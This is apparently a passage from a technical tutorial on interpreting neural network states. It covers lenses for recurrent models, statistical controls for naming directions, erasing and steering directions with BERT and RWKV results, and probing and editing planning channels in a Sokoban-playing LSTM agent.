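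These text decoders all take the residual stream of a transformer as input, not a recurrent state. The closest equivalent for recurrent models is the lens that Wang and Reid applied to Mamba, which outputs single words instead of sentences. On at least five of six kinds of task, its readings of the state and the residual stream together recovered more of the missing concepts than its readings of the residual stream alone.

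The lens has its own errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy gradients from some text positions corrupt the average it uses. Their improved version for transformers groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and learns how much to weight each group. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The same method might help with recurrent states, where the lens also averages gradients.

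In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Given the errors found so far, a text decoder's description of an unlabelled direction is best treated as a guess.

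### Ruling out luck

A researcher who compares 64 directions with 20 properties makes 1,280 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 64 of these comparisons will look significant even if no direction is related to any property. If only 100 independent words are labelled, the best match among 64 unrelated directions will typically have a correlation of about 0.25 with a given property.

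The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05 / 1,280, or about 0.00004. This is stricter than necessary when the properties overlap, as tense and verb form do. An alternative is to shuffle the labels 1,000 times and record the largest correlation among all 1,280 pairs each time. A correlation with the original labels is then significant only if it exceeds 95 per cent of those maxima. For states from running text, the shuffle should move whole sequences of labels, for the same reason as with probes.

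Held-out data can remove most of the problem. The researcher searches freely in half of the documents, writes down one name for one direction, and tests only that claim on the other half. The researcher should also put a few random directions through the whole procedure, including the search for a name. People and language models are good at finding a theme in any twenty passages, so the scores for random directions show how well a plausible name can do by chance.

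Repeat runs show whether there was a stable direction to name in the first place. If the analysis of a second text gives slightly different vectors, it is better to compare the subspaces they span. For two sets of r perpendicular directions of length 1, stored as the columns of V₁ and V₂, a simple measure is

overlap = ‖V₁ᵀ V₂‖² / r

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. Identical subspaces score 1. Two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space score about 5/64, or 0.08.

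Retraining the network from new random weights is a harder test. Unit 12 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 12 in another, so comparing the two direction vectors is meaningless. The researcher instead runs both networks on the same text and correlates the positions of their states along the two directions. A method that itself involves training needs repeat runs too. When Young retrained WriteSAE, hardly any of its items recurred. Evaluations can also be unstable. Bazzani and Mossing built a test of whether descriptions reveal that a model had made something up, but its results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use it to compare versions of their method.

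### Erasing a direction

A stable, well-named direction may still have no effect on what the network does. One test is to remove it. For a direction w, the projection

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

sets the state's position along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. The state (1, 2), for example, has position 2.2 along (0.6, 0.8), and erasing that direction leaves (−0.32, 0.24).

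Removing one direction rarely removes a property completely. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and continued until a probe could do no better than give the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT, a transformer, could still predict words from the altered vectors. Before any removal, it was right about 94 per cent of the time. The remaining columns are also in per cent:

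| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
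| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59 per cent of the time, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Part of speech clearly mattered. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations mattered too, but this is much less certain. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive.

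The results for phrases also depend on the setting. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. The effect is small, but the results no longer suggest that phrase boundaries are irrelevant to BERT's predictions.

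Erasure can also remove properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label back and retrained the output step. For part of speech, this restored accuracy to about its original level. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8 per cent, so the projection had removed something else too.

If a researcher erases number from a recurrent network's cell state only once, the hidden state or a later word may restore it. Erasing it from both states at every step prevents this, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed their two directions for modifiers such as "not" at every step. Setting the state's position along a direction to zero can also give it an unusual value. If normal states lie between 5 and 7 along w, moving them all to their average position changes them less. The control edit should use the same number of random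 directions and change the state by a similar amount, because a direction from PCA may hold much more variation than a random one.

### Copying or adding a value

Instead of deleting a value, a researcher can replace it with the value from another run. For a direction u of length 1,

h′ = h + (u · (h_source − h)) u

This gives the state the source's position along u and changes nothing else. If h comes from "The keys to the cabinet" and h_source from "The key to the cabinet", a network that uses u to represent grammatical number should shift its prediction from "are" towards "is". Copying along u alone therefore tests whether "number" is the right name for it, while copying the whole state, as in the drone experiment, shows only that the state affects the output.

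Steering adds a multiple of u. Larger multiples should have larger effects, and subtracting u should have the opposite effect. Paulo and colleagues used multipliers between about −3 and 3. Researchers usually add the vector at every new token in a transformer, but in the recurrent model RWKV, adding it once before the answer was enough because the state carried it forward. When Paulo and colleagues added the difference between the states after "Write about hate" and "Write about love", a story about dogs became one about sullen animals with scorched fur.

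Wang and Reid also found that they could steer Mamba models by editing only the recurrent state. In Mamba-3, however, also editing the residual stream could undo the effect of a successful state edit. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction.

### Edits that create unnatural states

One objection to all these tests is that an edited state may be unlike any that occurs in normal use. In the number example, the edited direction indicates a singular subject, while other traces of "keys" still indicate a plural one. The network did not learn to handle this combination in training, so a change in its output could be a malfunction rather than evidence of how it normally works.

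The size of an edit alone can cause this. Young reports that replacing the model's own write with one WriteSAE item at its natural size worked better than deleting the write 93.3 per cent of the time. When Young enlarged the item to the size of a real write, the replacement disturbed the model's predictions 13 times as much as deletion did.

Researchers can partly answer this objection by comparing the edit with random edits of the same size, making the smallest change that achieves the purpose, or taking the new value from a real run. They can also predict a specific result in advance. A malfunction can easily make a network perform worse, but it is unlikely to produce the particular sensible behavior that the researcher predicted. Even with these measures, an edit could activate a route to the output that is normally inactive.

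### Finding plans in an agent that plays Sokoban

Research on Sokoban agents has applied most of these tests to a recurrent network. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three LSTM layers whose states are laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per layer for every square. A channel is one of those 32 numbers across all the squares. The network updates its state three times before each move. It was rewarded for solving levels during training, and its designers did not build in any planning procedure.

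Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They took the labels from the rest of the game, using "never" when the move did not occur. Probes trained on the cell state at a single square did far better than probes trained on the visible board, even when the board probes were also given the neighbouring squares. This suggests that the network, not the probe, had computed the future moves.

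The decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a first attempt was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate as it waited.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. These are the success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar size for comparison:

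| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This result answers the objection about unnatural states well, because the agent had to complete a specific and coherent solution. One random vector isn't enough as a control. For the agent's route, the random vectors' success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points, so some of them must have worked quite often. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so the evidence is narrower than the number of levels suggests.

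*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* set a harder test, with about 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, it made the smallest change that raised a probe's output p · h to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) max(0, α − p · h)

If the output is already high enough, the state stays as it is. The study tried several values of α, because large ones made the agent act randomly and small ones had little effect. The results were:

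| Probe | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column uses a more lenient standard, counting a success if any of the alternatives worked. The study justifies this by noting that the agent seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. The agent also often returned to a better plan once the edits stopped. Its plan covers many squares and these edits changed only one, so the rest of the state was still inconsistent with them.

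The two studies seem to disagree about edits to the agent's own route, which worked over 90 per cent of the time in one and rarely in the other. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent's planned route affects its moves only while it isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues built levels around that situation and edited several squares at every step.

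Taufeeque and colleagues then examined all 96 channels and found that most were interpretable without a probe. They identified 59 "path channels". In a typical path channel, a high value at a square means that a box there will later move in the direction the channel represents. Some path channels represent moves in about the next ten steps and others represent later moves, so the network can store two plans for the same square.

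They tested these channels by setting each one's previous value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the board and the other channels. This removes the channel's memory but keeps its values closer to normal than forcing them to zero would. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 41.3 per cent for 37 path channels chosen at random and 10.5 per cent for the 37 non-path channels.

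Direct edits to the box channels changed the agent's move as intended 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits using the earlier box probe. For the agent channels, direct edits worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation but not a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The agent results support this conclusion, but the difference for boxes is within the margins of error, and the box probe had found something close to what the network uses.

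More importantly, Taufeeque and colleagues explained how the plan forms, which the probes could not reveal. Some weights start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Others extend each segment one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles travel back along a segment and erase it. Where two short-term directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. The 2024 study had found no mechanism for choosing between plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active, as this explanation predicts.

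They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The agent then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Four networks trained from other starting weights had the same kinds of channels and weights.

Labels still played a part in this success. Taufeeque and colleagues already knew from earlier probes to look for future moves, and they checked their channel names against the moves the agent later made. They could not name 21 of the 96 channels.
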